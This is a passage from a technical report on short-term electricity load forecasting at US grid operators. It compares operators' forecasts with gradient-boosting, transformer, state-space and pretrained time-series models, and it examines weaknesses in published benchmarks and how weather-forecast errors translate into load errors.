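Small systems have larger percentage errors because they have fewer customers whose surprises can cancel out. Suppose a region has ten zones of equal size, and the typical (root-mean-square) miss in each is 4%. If the ten errors are independent, the typical miss for the region is 4% ÷ √10, or about 1.3%. If the errors of any two zones have a correlation of ρ, it is

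4% × √((1 + 9ρ) ÷ 10)

which gives 2.4% when ρ is 0.3 and the full 4% when ρ is 1. Size therefore helps an operator least when the weather forecast is wrong in the same direction everywhere, as it was for PJM on 18 June.

Triebe and colleagues' data are consistent with this. Their 37 utilities had average loads between 102 and 10,300 MW, and the best model's average error ranged from 2.07% for the easiest utility to 7.35% for the hardest, with a median of 4.08%. Even the lowest of these errors is larger than the error for PJM as a whole, although the comparison is loose because these errors come from a research model tested on 2021 data. Earlier work that Triebe and colleagues cite found that accuracy improves steeply as loads grow to about 1 MW and more slowly above that.

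### A perfect hour with a 4,000 MW miss

An operator can recover a steady climb from hourly averages by drawing a line through them, but a real evening seldom follows the line.

In a hypothetical hour at sunset, the operator forecasts an average of 105,000 MW and expects net load to climb steadily. But the sun stays on the panels for the first 15 minutes, and then solar output drops sharply.

| Time | Expected | Actual | Expected minus actual |
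|---|---|---|---|
| 19:00 | 102,000 | 102,000 | 0 |
| 19:15 | 103,500 | 102,000 | +1,500 |
| 19:30 | 105,000 | 104,000 | +1,000 |
| 19:45 | 106,500 | 107,000 | −500 |
| 20:00 | 108,000 | 112,000 | −4,000 |

If net load moves in a straight line between readings, the actual average is also 105,000 MW, so the hourly forecast has an error of 0%. At 20:00, however, the operator needs 4,000 MW more than it expected. The speed of the climb may be the bigger problem. Plants were scheduled to add 100 MW a minute, but in the last 15 minutes they have to add about 333 MW a minute. The five-minute dispatch can detect the problem by 19:45, but it can only use plants that are already running or can start within minutes.

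PJM had a mild version of this on 6 April 2026. Reserves ran short in three five-minute intervals between 19:55 and 20:10, although the forecast of the day's peak was within 3% of the actual value. Smith and Kimmel attribute the shortage to load rising quickly while trade with neighbouring regions was also changing.

PJM recorded 34 reserve shortages on eight days in February, and Smith and Kimmel attribute all of them to load coming in above forecast. Twelve came on the morning of 9 February, between 6:35 and 7:50. None fell on the two days when PJM's forecast from the evening before had underestimated the peak by more than 3%. The shortage on 4 February came at 22:30, although the forecast for that day's peak had been too high. A day-ahead score is evidently a poor guide to whether the forecast will be good enough at 7:20 in the morning, when load is climbing fastest. Shortages also depend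 on which plants are running and how fast they can respond, so the 34 shortages don't directly measure forecast error.

Most forecast errors within the hour do no harm. PJM aims to keep its imbalance within the limit set by NERC's standard in 99% of minutes, and it beat that goal every month from January 2025 through June 2026. A long time step adds cost mainly because the operator keeps spare plants running for the times of day when demand changes quickly.

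### From zones to nodes

PJM forecasts load by zone, and MISO's operators use forecasts for its member utilities. But power flows through individual substations, also called nodes or buses. Triebe and colleagues asked whether an operator could forecast load at each one. Two of the paper's contributors work for MISO, which supplied the data.

The data covered hourly net load for all 37 MISO utilities from January 2018 to September 2021, and also included every node of one smaller, unnamed utility. About a quarter of those nodes had too little usable data, which left about 100, with average loads from 0.16 to 37 MW. The training data ran from 2018 to 2020, and the test data covered the first nine months of 2021.

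Their model adds up separate estimates for the long-term trend, the time of day, week and year, holidays, the last 15 days of load, and the temperature forecast. They used it in three ways:

- Forecast the whole utility, then divide the total among nodes in their historical proportions.
- Train one model on all the nodes together, forecast each node, and add the results.
- Sort the nodes into three groups with similar load patterns, train one model for each group, and add the results.

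| Method | Average miss for the whole utility (MW) | Average miss at one node (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast the total and divide it | 13.09 | 7.79 |
| One model for all nodes | 12.75 | 0.38 |
| Three models for three groups | 11.92 | 0.39 |

The error in the utility's total falls by 9% at best, while the error at the nodes appears to fall by about 95%, which is hard to believe. The paper doesn't give the utility's load, but if its percentage error was within the range found for the 37 utilities, a miss of 13 MW implies a total load of roughly 180 to 630 MW, or 2 to 6 MW at an average node. An average miss of 7.79 MW would then exceed the average node's load, and a forecast of zero at every node would probably have done better. Something is likely wrong with how the test divided the total, so the result is weak evidence about the proportions that PJM's market uses by default.

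A better baseline is the simplest forecast that Triebe and colleagues tried, which copies the load from 48 hours earlier. The single model beat it by 14% at the nodes, a real but modest gain for a model that also uses the temperature forecast.

The node forecasts also show how much of the error cancels when the nodes are added together. With about 100 nodes and an average miss of 0.38 MW at each, the misses would add up to about 38 MW if none cancelled. The miss for the whole utility was 12.75 MW, so about two thirds of the error cancelled. Around noon on one Friday in the test, the utility's error shrank, which would have made the forecast seem to be improving, even though the errors at its nodes grew. An error in the opposite direction at one large node had offset the rest.

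The gain for the total shrank when the researchers scored it against the utility's own load record, which comes from different measurements than the node data. The best node-based method's average miss was then only 5% smaller, and its RMSE was slightly worse. Forecasting by node would show MISO where the load is, but on this evidence it would do little to make the total more accurate.

Operators are limited by how little time people have to check and adjust forecasts, not by computing power. Training the model on all the nodes took less than an hour, and forecasting a day's load for every node took less than a second. Many operators fit a separate model to each utility's load. Doing the same for each node would multiply the number of models more than a hundredfold, and each could drift or break in its own way. The load at a node is also erratic, because a single factory or solar farm can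 dominate it, and it may look nothing like the load at a neighbouring node. Training a separate model for each group of nodes improved the forecast of total load but made the node forecasts slightly worse, because each model had less data.

Triebe and colleagues suggest that operators keep watching the utility totals and open the node forecasts only when something looks wrong. After a hurricane, for example, a forecaster could set the disconnected nodes to zero, which would lower the total by the right amount, instead of guessing what share of the region's load was lost. They did not try this in a control room, and their node results come from a single utility.

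### Forecasts without a range

Like PJM, CAISO gives a single demand figure for each hour in its public reports, without a range, and a single peak for each day. The closest it comes to posting a range is its reserve requirements for errors in net load, which it derives from high and low percentiles of past errors. It aims for each requirement to cover the error 90% of the time, but in June 2026 both the upward and the downward requirement for its own area covered it more often than that.

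New England has a prototype forecast that gives a range, but had not published it as of March 2026. Its staff were running the prototype every day and viewing the results on an internal page. In about three months of daily runs, actual load was below the forecast's 10% level 11.1% of the time and below its 90% level 90.8% of the time. It fell between the two levels 79.7% of the time, close to the intended 80%.

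That is a good result for a first attempt, but it covers one stretch of the year, and Roberts notes that the winter forecasts ran low. A band can also be right on average but too wide in settled weather and too narrow in storms, when accuracy matters. One of the prototype's two components builds its band from past errors in the weather forecast. When the weather forecast was good and the error came from the load model, that band became so narrow that actual load fell outside it, even when the central forecast was decent.

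## How much better are newer machine-learning models?

Operators' neural networks follow a design from the 1990s, and researchers have since built far larger models. When PJM tested newer methods on its own load in 2024, the best one cut the typical error by 20 to 31%. In other comparisons, the new model's error ranges from almost twice the operator's to less than a third of it. Much of that spread comes from the design of the tests, which often give the new model weather readings that no forecaster would have a day ahead.

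### One step of gradient boosting

Gradient boosting starts from a crude forecast and corrects it with hundreds or thousands of small decision trees. Each tree sorts past hours into groups by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the temperature was above 88 °F, and gives each group its own correction.

The forecaster first puts past data in a table with one row per hour. In PJM's test, Wu and colleagues filled each row with calendar details (year, month, weekday, hour, holiday), the weather in the target hour, and the change in temperature over the three hours on either side. They also included the load and temperature at the moment of forecasting and at the same hour on earlier days.

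Four invented rows, all for 17:00 in July, are enough to work one step. The starting forecast is their average load, 130,000 MW.

| Day | Temperature | Actual load (MW) | Actual minus starting forecast (MW) | Forecast after first tree (MW) | Actual minus new forecast (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 75 °F | 114,000 | −16,000 | 125,000 | −11,000 |
| Thursday | 85 °F | 126,000 | −4,000 | 125,000 | +1,000 |
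| Monday | 92 °F | 146,000 | +16,000 | 135,000 | +11,000 |
| Saturday | 92 °F | 134,000 | +4,000 | 135,000 | −1,000 |

The computer tries every question the table allows and scores each one by the squared error that remains after each group gets its own average correction. With errors measured in thousands of MW, their squares add up to 544 at the start. Splitting the hours at 88 °F leaves 144, splitting them at 80 °F leaves 203, and separating Saturday from the other days leaves 523, so the first tree splits at 88 °F. Load averaged 10,000 MW below the starting forecast in the two cooler hours and 10,000 MW above it in the two hotter hours.

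The computer applies only part of that correction, here half, so that no single tree has too much influence. The forecast falls to 125,000 MW for the cooler hours and rises to 135,000 MW for the hotter ones. The next tree repeats the process on the errors in the last column, and its best split is at 80 °F. In a test on New England data, the XGBoost model in *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England* (Ghanavati and Mosallaei, 2026) had about 2,600 trees, each with at most three splits in a row, and applied about 6% of each correction.

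A tree can separate hot Saturdays from hot Mondays with several questions in a row, so nobody has to write a term for hot weekends, as they would in a regression. But every correction is an average of past errors, so trees can't extend a trend. If the hottest Monday in the table was 92 °F, an otherwise identical Monday at 100 °F gets the same forecast.

### Models that process a sequence

Other model families process recent hours as a sequence instead of a table. A recurrent network goes through the hours one at a time, updating a running summary that is typically a few hundred numbers. The usual version, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), has "gates" that set how much of the old summary to keep and how much of the new hour to add. In PJM's test, an LSTM summarized the past 24 hours this way and then forecast the next 24.

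A state-space model also keeps a running summary, but it updates the summary with weighted sums. With one number, the rule might be

new state = 0.9 × old state + 0.1 × latest load

A lasting jump of 1,000 MW in load then moves the state by 100 MW in the first hour and by 271 MW after three. Engineers write the equations for older state-space models. Newer ones such as S-Mamba and PowerMamba fit the equations to data and let the weights change with the input, so the model can drop old information faster when conditions change.

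A transformer scores each piece of the input against every other piece and takes an average that favours high scores, rather than keeping a running summary. The usual formula raises e to each score and divides by the total, so three past afternoons with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. Designs differ mainly in what counts as a piece. PatchTST cuts the load history into 16-hour patches, while iTransformer treats the whole history of one variable as a single piece, which lets it compare load with temperature directly.

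A pretrained time-series model is a large neural network, often a transformer, trained on many unrelated series. Amazon's Chronos-2, for example, has 119 million coefficients. It can forecast a grid's load without training on that grid's data (zero-shot forecasting), or an engineer can first fine-tune it on the grid's history. For *surge-fm-v3*, the developer Tylerbry1 fine-tuned it for 53 US grids in about seven minutes on one graphics processor. The resulting model forecasts 21 quantiles of load for each hour instead of a single number.

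### PJM's test

Wu and colleagues tested XGBoost, a neural network, an LSTM and a transformer. They trained each model on the previous seven years of data and tested it from April 2023 to May 2024, moving forward a month at a time. XGBoost was slightly more accurate than the others and much faster to run, so they reported its results in detail.

For the whole region, Wu and colleagues compared it with PJM's production forecast. The results are in two pairs, headed "Economic Benefit" and "Reliability Benefit", and neither gives a forecast hour. Elsewhere, they identify the important forecast times as 10:00, just before bidding closes, and 18:00, when a reliability run starts. The pairs therefore probably belong to those hours, in that order. The later forecast would then also have the smaller errors, as expected.

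| Forecast probably made at | Production forecast, RMSE (MW) | XGBoost, RMSE (MW) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 1,909 | 1,523 | 20% |
| 18:00 | 1,835 | 1,267 | 31% |

XGBoost cut the typical error from 2.2% to 1.7% of PJM's average load in the first case and from 2.1% to 1.4% in the second. These are large gains on a grid whose load averages about 88,000 MW.

XGBoost's lead may also be partly an illusion. Wu and colleagues list the target hour's temperature, dew point, wind speed and cloud cover among the inputs but don't say whether these were forecasts or later measurements. The production forecast had to rely on weather forecasts. On PJM's hottest days, a temperature change of one degree Fahrenheit changes load by more than either model's typical error. If XGBoost used measured weather, that could account for much of its lead.

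### The zone that did not improve

Wu and colleagues report that XGBoost improved the forecast in every large zone except Dominion, in and around Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. Load was falling slowly across the region as a whole but rising in Dominion, where 15 new data centres connected in 2023. Data centres there drew 2,700 MW on average in 2022 and 3,200 MW in 2023, and that 500 MW increase was larger than the model's typical error for the zone. XGBoost's decision trees average over past loads, in this case seven years of smaller ones, so they tend to forecast too low where load is growing, even when the latest load is among the inputs.

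To correct the bias, Wu and colleagues trained a second XGBoost model on the errors of the first. Its only two inputs are the first model's forecast and the hour of the day. They deliberately kept it weak so that it would learn steady bias and not noise. If forecasts near 12,000 MW at 3:00 have tended to be 250 MW too low, it adds about 250 MW to the next such forecast.

| Forecast made at | Day forecast | Production, RMSE (MW) | XGBoost alone, RMSE (MW) | XGBoost with correction, RMSE (MW) |
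|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Same day | 371 | 393 | 326 |
| 10:00 | Next day | 407 | 398 | 356 |
| 18:00 | Same day | 256 | 313 | 243 |
| 18:00 | Next day | 390 | 351 | 312 |

Wu and colleagues label these figures "RTO", their term for the whole region, but the errors are too small to be for more than one zone, and the rest of their discussion suggests that zone is Dominion. If so, XGBoost alone was worse than PJM's production forecast for the rest of the current day and slightly better for the next day. With the correction, it beat the production forecast in all four cases, by 5 to 20%. The correction did not change the forecasts for other zones.

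### What happened to the model

PJM does not appear to have announced putting the XGBoost load model into service. Four months after the presentation, *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) still described the machine-learning work on load forecasts as analysis that PJM planned to continue.

A good model can fail to reach the control room. A team of PJM staff, volunteering alongside their normal jobs, found that XGBoost forecast the power traded with some neighbouring grids exceptionally well. PJM planned to put the model into service but ended the project because nobody had the job of evaluating and maintaining it.

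PJM's published errors have been low since. Smith and Kimmel put the average hourly error at 1.18% for September 2025 and 1.02% for October. According to RTO Insider's *PJM Operating Committee Briefs* (2025), staff reported a peak error of 1.17% for November and described it as a continuing improvement. But those were mild autumn months, and the error was back at 1.76% in February 2026. Monthly averages can't show whether the model improved or the month was easy to forecast. To find out, PJM would have to run the old and new models on the same days with the same weather forecasts.

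### The 2026 benchmarks

Hong and colleagues compared an LSTM, two transformers and two state-space models on about four years of hourly load from six US operators. Each model received ten days of past load and forecast the next one to seven days. The most accurate model varied by grid. PatchTST had the lowest MAPE in 15 of the 30 combinations of grid and horizon, one of the two state-space models in 14, iTransformer in one and the LSTM in none. For PJM, day-ahead MAPE ranged from 2.97% for S-Mamba to 3.59% for the LSTM, and the lowest at seven days was 6.93%.

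The larger differences came from adding weather.

| Grid | Best model with load and calendar only, MAPE | Best model with weather added, MAPE | Operator's published error, as Hong and colleagues cite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 2.97% | 2.73% | about 1.9% |
| New England | 5.86% | 3.62% | about 2.1% |
| Texas | 2.85% | 1.96% | about 2.7% |

Even with measured weather as input, the models' forecasts were still much less accurate than those of the grid operators in PJM and New England. They beat the operator only in Texas, where the operator's figure comes from a 2021 presentation, while the weather test covers November 2023 to November 2025. Hong and colleagues attribute the gap to practices they deliberately left out, such as blending several models, retraining often and having analysts correct the result.

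The gains from adding weather data are also less certain than they look. Hong and colleagues tested the weather models differently and warn against comparing their errors with those in the main benchmark. Yet the load-only errors in the weather comparison match the main benchmark to the hundredth of a percentage point in all 30 cases they share. If Hong and colleagues reused the main benchmark's figures, part of the measured benefit of weather data may come from a difference in test dates.

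Ghanavati and Mosallaei found a much wider gap between families. They forecast New England's total daily energy use, training on 770 days and testing on 165. CatBoost, another boosting program, had a MAPE of 1.87% and XGBoost 2.06%, against 5.39% for a transformer and 5.43% for an LSTM. Feeding the transformer's output into CatBoost made its forecasts worse. Large networks have many coefficients to fit, and 770 daily totals are very little data for them. With seven years of hourly data at PJM, the trees were still ahead, but only slightly.

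Both results favour trees for an operator with a well-kept table of inputs. Trees still can't extrapolate, so *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (Nikseresht, 2026) combines them with a regression. The regression models the level, the trend and the response to temperature, all of which may go beyond the range of the training data. Boosted trees then correct the regression's errors for effects with natural limits, such as humidity.

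The regression also models how slowly buildings warm and cool. It replaces the current temperature's effect with a weighted average of the effects from the current and past hours. Because a region mixes light and heavy buildings, the weights fade slowly. In Nikseresht's worked example they are 1/2 for the current hour, then 1/8, 1/16 and 5/128, and almost 20% of the total weight lies more than seven hours back. Exponential smoothing with the same weight on the current hour puts only 0.4% that far back. The fitted model for heating was close to this slow pattern in both regions.

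Nikseresht issued each forecast at 10:00 for the whole next day, 15 to 38 hours ahead, as an operator would. The tests used fourteen years of data from New England and five from PJM, including the 2020 pandemic. The model's average error was lower than that of the best of ten rival models, by 15.7% in New England and 10.3% in PJM. Every model received measured temperatures, so the comparison is fair, but it leaves out one of an operator's main problems, which is having to rely on temperature forecasts.

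The evidence on pretrained models is thinner. *Time Series Foundation Models for Energy Load Forecasting on Consumer Hardware* (2026) tests four of them on Texas load without fine-tuning. Their forecasts kept improving as the input history grew from one day to about 85 days, while Prophet, a widely used curve-fitting tool, failed badly when the history was short. The quality of the pretrained models' forecast ranges varied far more. Chronos-2's were almost exactly the right width, Moirai-2's were too narrow, and TTM's were useless.

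### Did an open model beat six operators?

In April 2026, tylergibbs1 (2026) announced in *Open load forecasts that beat US grid operators on 6 of 7* that the 53-grid version of Chronos-2 that Tylerbry1 published had beaten the forecasts six of the seven large US operators "use to schedule generation". The test covered 2025, which the training data did not include, and compared the model's average error in MW with that of the day-ahead forecasts that operators file with the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US energy statistics agency.

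According to the project's notes, the model was given measured temperatures for the hours it was forecasting, and using weather forecasts instead would make its percentage errors an estimated 10 to 20% worse. The third column below includes this increase. The last column is the operator's error divided by the grid's average load. For every grid except PJM, that load is calculated from the model's errors in MW and in per cent.

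| Grid | Open model (MW) | Open model, 10 to 20% worse (MW) | Operator's filing (MW) | Filing's error as a share of average load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England | 577 | 635–692 | 306 | 2.3% |
| New York | 501 | 551–601 | 560 | 3.2% |
| Texas | 1,215 | 1,337–1,458 | 1,366 | 2.8% |
| MISO | 1,450 | 1,595–1,740 | 1,786 | 2.4% |
| PJM | 1,937 | 2,131–2,324 | 3,297 | 3.7% |
| SPP (central plains) | 896 | 986–1,075 | 2,590 | 8.1% |
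| California | 652 | 717–782 | 2,098 | 8.4% |

With the penalty, the comparison is about even in New York and Texas, the model is narrowly ahead in MISO, and it falls further behind in New England. It keeps a clear lead only in PJM, SPP and California, where the operators' filings look wrong.

California's filed forecasts are off by more than 8%, while CAISO reports a day-ahead error of about 2.3% for the summer of 2026. In both California and SPP, the filed forecasts were less accurate than reusing the previous day's load. No operator could use such forecasts to schedule plants for a year without anyone noticing. PJM's filed forecasts are off by about 3.7%, roughly three times the error that Smith and Kimmel reported for September and October 2025.

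Under EIA's instructions for Form EIA-930, operators file "Yesterday's hourly day-ahead demand forecast for today" by 7 a.m. Eastern time. The field's definition doesn't specify at what hour the operator must have made the forecast, or require it to be the one used for scheduling. An operator could therefore comply by filing an early version that dispatchers later changed.

Demand may also mean different things in the two series. For the EIA filing, each operator calculates it as generation inside its boundary minus net exports. Catalyst Cooperative's *EIA Form 930*, a guide to the data, explains that many operators count demand differently in their own operations, because they serve some customers outside their boundary while other suppliers serve some inside it. EIA also publishes the numbers as the operators submit them, with outliers and gaps. A model trained on EIA's version adapts to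 all this. An operator's forecast aims at the operator's own version, so any steady difference between the two versions is counted as forecast error.

The open model also had the advantage of more recent data. It forecast each 24-hour block using load data up to the start of the block, whereas an operator that issues its day-ahead forecast at 10:00 doesn't yet have load data for the 14 hours before midnight.

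One of the project's figures is also wrong. Its notes list the model's MAPE for PJM as 1.22%, but an average error of 1,937 MW would be 1.22% only if load averaged about 159,000 MW, which is close to PJM's all-time peak. At PJM's real average load, the error is about 2.2%. The notes on an earlier version (Tylerbry1, *surge-fm-v2*) list about 1.7%.

The model came close to the accuracy of the Texas and New York operators with public data, one temperature series per grid and a few minutes of fine-tuning. That is impressive, and a company without a forecasting team could make good use of it. But the claim that it beat the forecasts operators schedule with does not hold for the three grids where its margins were biggest. In New England, where the filed forecast's error is close to the operator's published accuracy, the model's error was nearly twice as large.

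Companies that sell forecasts make similar claims. AG2 (2026), whose customers trade power, advertises an 18.7% improvement over PJM's load model. A buyer would want to know the test dates, the hour the forecasts were issued and the weather data used before relying on that figure.

### Why gains shrink in service

The most common flaw in these tests is using measured weather instead of weather forecasts. Even when every model gets the same measured weather, the test exaggerates what an operator would gain by switching. Suppose the load model and the weather forecast each independently cause a typical error of 1.5%. Their combined error is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or 2.12%. A new model that cuts its own part by 15.7%, Nikseresht's margin for New England, lowers the total to 1.96%, a gain of 7.5%, which is less than half of what the test showed.

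Training on measured weather does further harm. The model learns to weight temperature as if it were known exactly, but in use it receives a forecast with errors. *Multi-Modal Deep Learning for Energy Demand Forecasting*, an online demonstration for New England, trained its model on after-the-fact weather maps for the hours ahead but had to substitute real forecasts when running live, so its inputs no longer resembled its training data. The direct remedy is to score a model once with forecasts and once with measurements, as *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Models for ERCOT Short Term Load Forecasting* (2025), a Virginia Tech thesis on Texas load, does.

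Researchers can also accidentally tune a model on the test period. Ghanavati and Mosallaei avoided this by choosing their settings on a separate 165-day period before the test. Wu and colleagues found Dominion's bias in their test and then designed a correction for it. If they scored the correction on the same months, as they seem to have done, its 5 to 20% advantage is probably somewhat overstated.

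A new model also looks better when it is compared with weak ones. Many papers use the mean absolute scaled error, which divides a model's average error by that of a naive forecast such as yesterday's load. The earlier open model scored 0.49 on this measure, and its XGBoost rival scored 0.90, barely better than the naive forecast. The rival was a poor version of XGBoost, since PJM's XGBoost model beat a professional forecast. Beating it is little evidence that a pretrained model is better than good boosted trees.

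A live system also has to cope with inputs that arrive late or wrong. A researcher can fill a gap in old data by interpolating between the readings on either side, but a control room does not yet have the later reading. Walter and colleagues note that models running on real-time data need a complex setup to handle the data and check its quality, and that accuracy can decline so gradually that staff struggle to decide when to retrain a model. Accuracy fell suddenly during the pandemic, when PJM's weekday peaks dropped by an average of 10.4% between March and May 2020 and years of training data became misleading at once. Ghanavati and Mosallaei later found that their model did 1.7% better on late-2022 data without its inputs on Covid cases and deaths, because people no longer changed their electricity use in response.

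Dispatchers also have to justify the forecasts they use, and Walter and colleagues list the difficulty of explaining a model's output among the risks of AI. Hertel and Nikoltchovska (2026) propose a partial solution for pretrained models, which can run without some of their inputs. Comparing forecasts made with and without temperature, for example, gives an estimate of how many megawatts temperature contributed to the prediction.

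### What an outsider can still remove

These faults make many claims about new models too strong, but there is still decent evidence that operators' forecasts could be better. If a forecast used all the available information, its past errors would not help predict its next error, but for operators' forecasts in Europe they do.

In *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the day-ahead load forecasts that transmission operators publish for seven European market zones. They built two models to correct the published forecasts. One learned a fixed pattern of errors from older data, and the other kept adjusting to recent errors. They then blended the original forecast with the two corrected ones, using weights that depend on recent performance.

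After each result comes in, the program multiplies every weight by a factor that is smaller for larger errors, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. For example, the weights might be 80% for the operator's forecast and 10% for each of the two correctors, with factors of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The products are 0.64, 0.09 and 0.10, which rescale to 77%, 11% and 12%. If a corrector does badly, its weight shrinks and the blend moves back towards the operator's forecast.

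The blend lowered the mean squared error in all seven zones, by anywhere from almost nothing to 57%, which is about 34% in RMSE. Zones where the operator's forecast was less accurate generally improved more. Where that forecast was already very good, the correctors alone made it worse, roughly doubling the squared error in the worst case. The blend avoided this only because it gave the correctors little weight.

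The gains also depended on which record of actual load Kim and colleagues used. European operators publish a provisional figure quickly and a settled one months later. Correctors trained on provisional figures and scored on settled ones improved forecasts in only four of the seven zones, because they had learned a bias in the provisional data. Training on settled figures restored the gain in all seven, but Kim and colleagues assumed that those figures arrived immediately or after thirty days. With a delay of several months, the corrections would be more out of date and the gains probably smaller.

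Weather forecasts contain predictable errors as well. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition on Post-covid Day-ahead Electricity Load* (2021) describes the winning entry in a contest to forecast load 16 to 40 hours ahead from real weather forecasts. The errors in the temperature and cloud cover forecasts followed a pattern that lasted more than two days, so the winners corrected the forecasts before using them.

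An operator is better placed than an outsider to make such corrections because it has its own metered load and a record of every forecast it issued. PJM's second model for Dominion makes this kind of correction and takes little computing power to run. It corrects errors that persist from one day to the next, so it would have done little on a day like 18 June 2026, when the weather forecast was wrong.

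## Where does the remaining error come from?

A correction learned from past errors removes only the errors that repeat. A backcast like PJM's can split each remaining error into a part from the weather forecast and a part from other sources.

Suppose the forecast was 140,000 MW, load came in at 146,000 MW, and rerunning the model with the observed weather gives 144,000 MW. The weather forecast accounts for 4,000 MW of the miss. The other 2,000 MW came from the load model, or from customers who did something its training data didn't cover. The two parts can also cancel. If load had been 140,000 MW with the same rerun result, the forecast would have looked perfect, although the weather input and the model each contributed a 4,000 MW error in opposite directions.

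PJM's monthly reports describe the causes of large misses but don't give this split in megawatts, so the evidence on weather's average share is indirect. The developer of the open model for 53 US grids estimated that its errors would be 10 to 20% larger with forecast temperatures than with measured ones. If weather errors and model errors are independent, weather causes 17 to 31% of the squared error (1 − 1/1.1² and 1 − 1/1.2²). *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (2026), a study of electricity market data, found that using weather runs one day older made a vendor's wind forecasts 25 to 35% less accurate, but its demand forecasts only 1.5 to 3% less accurate. If weather caused most of the average demand error, the older runs should have made the demand forecasts worse than that. This is weak evidence, though, because the vendor's demand forecasts also had an unexplained quirk that appeared with all three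 weather models.

Weather is probably a minority of the error on an average day, then. The worst days are another matter.

### From degrees to megawatts

The load error caused by a temperature error is roughly the temperature error multiplied by the slope of load against temperature. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, gives both numbers. In PJM's Chicago zone, each degree Fahrenheit of daily high above 75 °F adds about 340 to 480 MW to peak load. The best public US forecast of the next day's high had a root-mean-square error of 2.7 °F at 11:00 Eastern, when PJM's day-ahead bidding closes, averaged over seven cities and all seasons. The product is a load error of about 920 to 1,300 MW in that one zone. By the evening the temperature error had fallen only to 2.45 °F.

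Temperature forecasts are better in late summer, when the typical error is about 2 °F, and errors in different places partly cancel. If PJM's territory consisted of ten equally weighted areas, and the errors of any two had a correlation of 0.3, the regional average would typically be off by about 1.2 °F. At PJM's hot-weather slope of 2,600 MW per degree, that would cause an error of about 3,200 MW, or 2.3% of a 140,000 MW peak, even with a perfect load model. A regional temperature error of 1.6 °F is enough to push the load forecast error past PJM's 3% target.

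The same temperature error causes a much smaller load error in mild weather, when PJM's load changes half as much per degree. In Triebe and colleagues' model of MISO's load, the temperature at which cooling demand gives way to heating demand differs by hour of the day. Load also rises steeply as temperatures fall in cold weather. According to PJM's *Cold Weather Operations* (2026), the region's average low fell from 26 °F on Saturday 13 December 2025 to 13 °F on Sunday, while the daily peak rose from 111,000 to 132,200 MW. That is about 1,600 MW per degree, though wind and snow contributed to the increase.

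Heat by itself adds much less error than unforecast heat. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) compared temperature with the size of the error in 113,376 hourly forecasts for California. Errors grew by 24 MW per degree Celsius, but temperature explained under 3% of their variation (correlation 0.16). The average error was only 3.4% larger above 30 °C.

### PJM's eight bad days in June

Smith and Kimmel give a cause for every day in June 2026 on which PJM missed the peak by more than 3%.

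| Date | Miss at the peak | Average miss over the day | PJM's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | 3.17% too low | 0.41% | Warmer than forecast |
| 3 June | 5.46% too low | 1.95% | Warmer than forecast |
| 5 June | 3.89% too high | 1.87% | Cooler than forecast in several zones |
| 6 June | 4.31% too high | 2.45% | Thunderstorms lowered temperatures |
| 9 June | 3.99% too low | 3.82% | Less rain and cloud than forecast in the Ohio Valley |
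| 10 June | 6.00% too low | 2.65% | Early heat, then storms that moved the peak earlier |
| 18 June | 7.47% too high | 2.81% | Much cooler than forecast across the region |
| 23 June | 3.66% too high | 0.52% | Storms hit the east harder than forecast |

The slopes make these explanations plausible. The miss of about 9,000 MW on 18 June would require the region to have been 3.5 °F cooler than forecast if demand changes by 2,600 MW per degree, or about 7 °F cooler if it changes by 1,300 MW per degree. Either is possible when a whole weather system arrives early. But the explanations are PJM's own and only a few words long, so they don't rule out that the load model added to the miss.

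Four of the misses were too high and four too low, so there was no steady bias to remove. Six of the eight fell on pairs of consecutive days. Both misses in a pair were in the same direction, and the direction reversed from one pair to the next. A correction based on the latest error would have adjusted the forecast in the right direction on the second day of each pair (3, 6 and 10 June). If it had carried over to the start of the next pair, it would have made the forecasts for 5 and 9 June worse.

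### Better weather forecasts

The easiest improvement is to use several weather forecasts at once. In *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models*, de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026) ran the same load model for France on three weather forecasts, one from the French weather service and two from ECMWF, the European forecasting centre. They then averaged the three load forecasts.

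| Weather input, 24 hours ahead | Load RMSE in 2023 (MW) | Load RMSE in 2024 (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| French weather service | 1,117 | 1,004 |
| ECMWF, single high-resolution run | 1,112 | 1,000 |
| ECMWF, ensemble | 1,251 | 1,072 |
| Plain average of the three load forecasts | 1,097 | 957 |

The plain average beat the best single source by 1.3% in 2023 and 4.3% in 2024, and more elaborate weights added little. A model that widened its range on days when the three weather forecasts diverged estimated the 1% and 99% levels 21% and 17% better than a model that used only the French service. An operator that already buys several weather forecasts could do this at little cost.

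Machine-learned weather models are another candidate. They learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere, and run much faster than conventional models. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025) fine-tuned one on readings from weather stations, and its temperature forecasts had lower error than those of the other models compared, at every lead time up to five days. *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) found that adding ECMWF's learned model to a blend of two conventional ones improved the blend, even where the learned model was less accurate than one of the others.

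According to the same study, learned models can struggle with small-scale weather. Thunderstorms are one example, and storms, rain or cloud were involved in four of PJM's eight June misses. Rohwer (2026), in *Using AI for Operational Forecast Production*, a presentation from a German company that forecasts wind and solar output, says the learned models still lack some relevant variables and are not detailed enough in time and space.

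Even a clear gain in temperature accuracy improves load forecasts only modestly. If weather causes 17 to 31% of the squared load error, cutting the temperature error by 10% cuts the average load error by about 2 to 3%. Crosier proposes taking temperature forecasts from the odds on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on tomorrow's high temperature. Forecasts implied by Kalshi prices were about 10% more accurate than the best public forecast, which Crosier equates to over 100 MW on each summer day in the Chicago zone. But this estimate applies a year-round advantage to summer. From July to October, the market's lead was only 1 to 4% of an error of about 2 °F, equivalent to 7 to 38 MW. Over the full year, its lead over an optimal combination of all the public forecasts was only 3 to 4%.

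### Sunshine the operator does not meter

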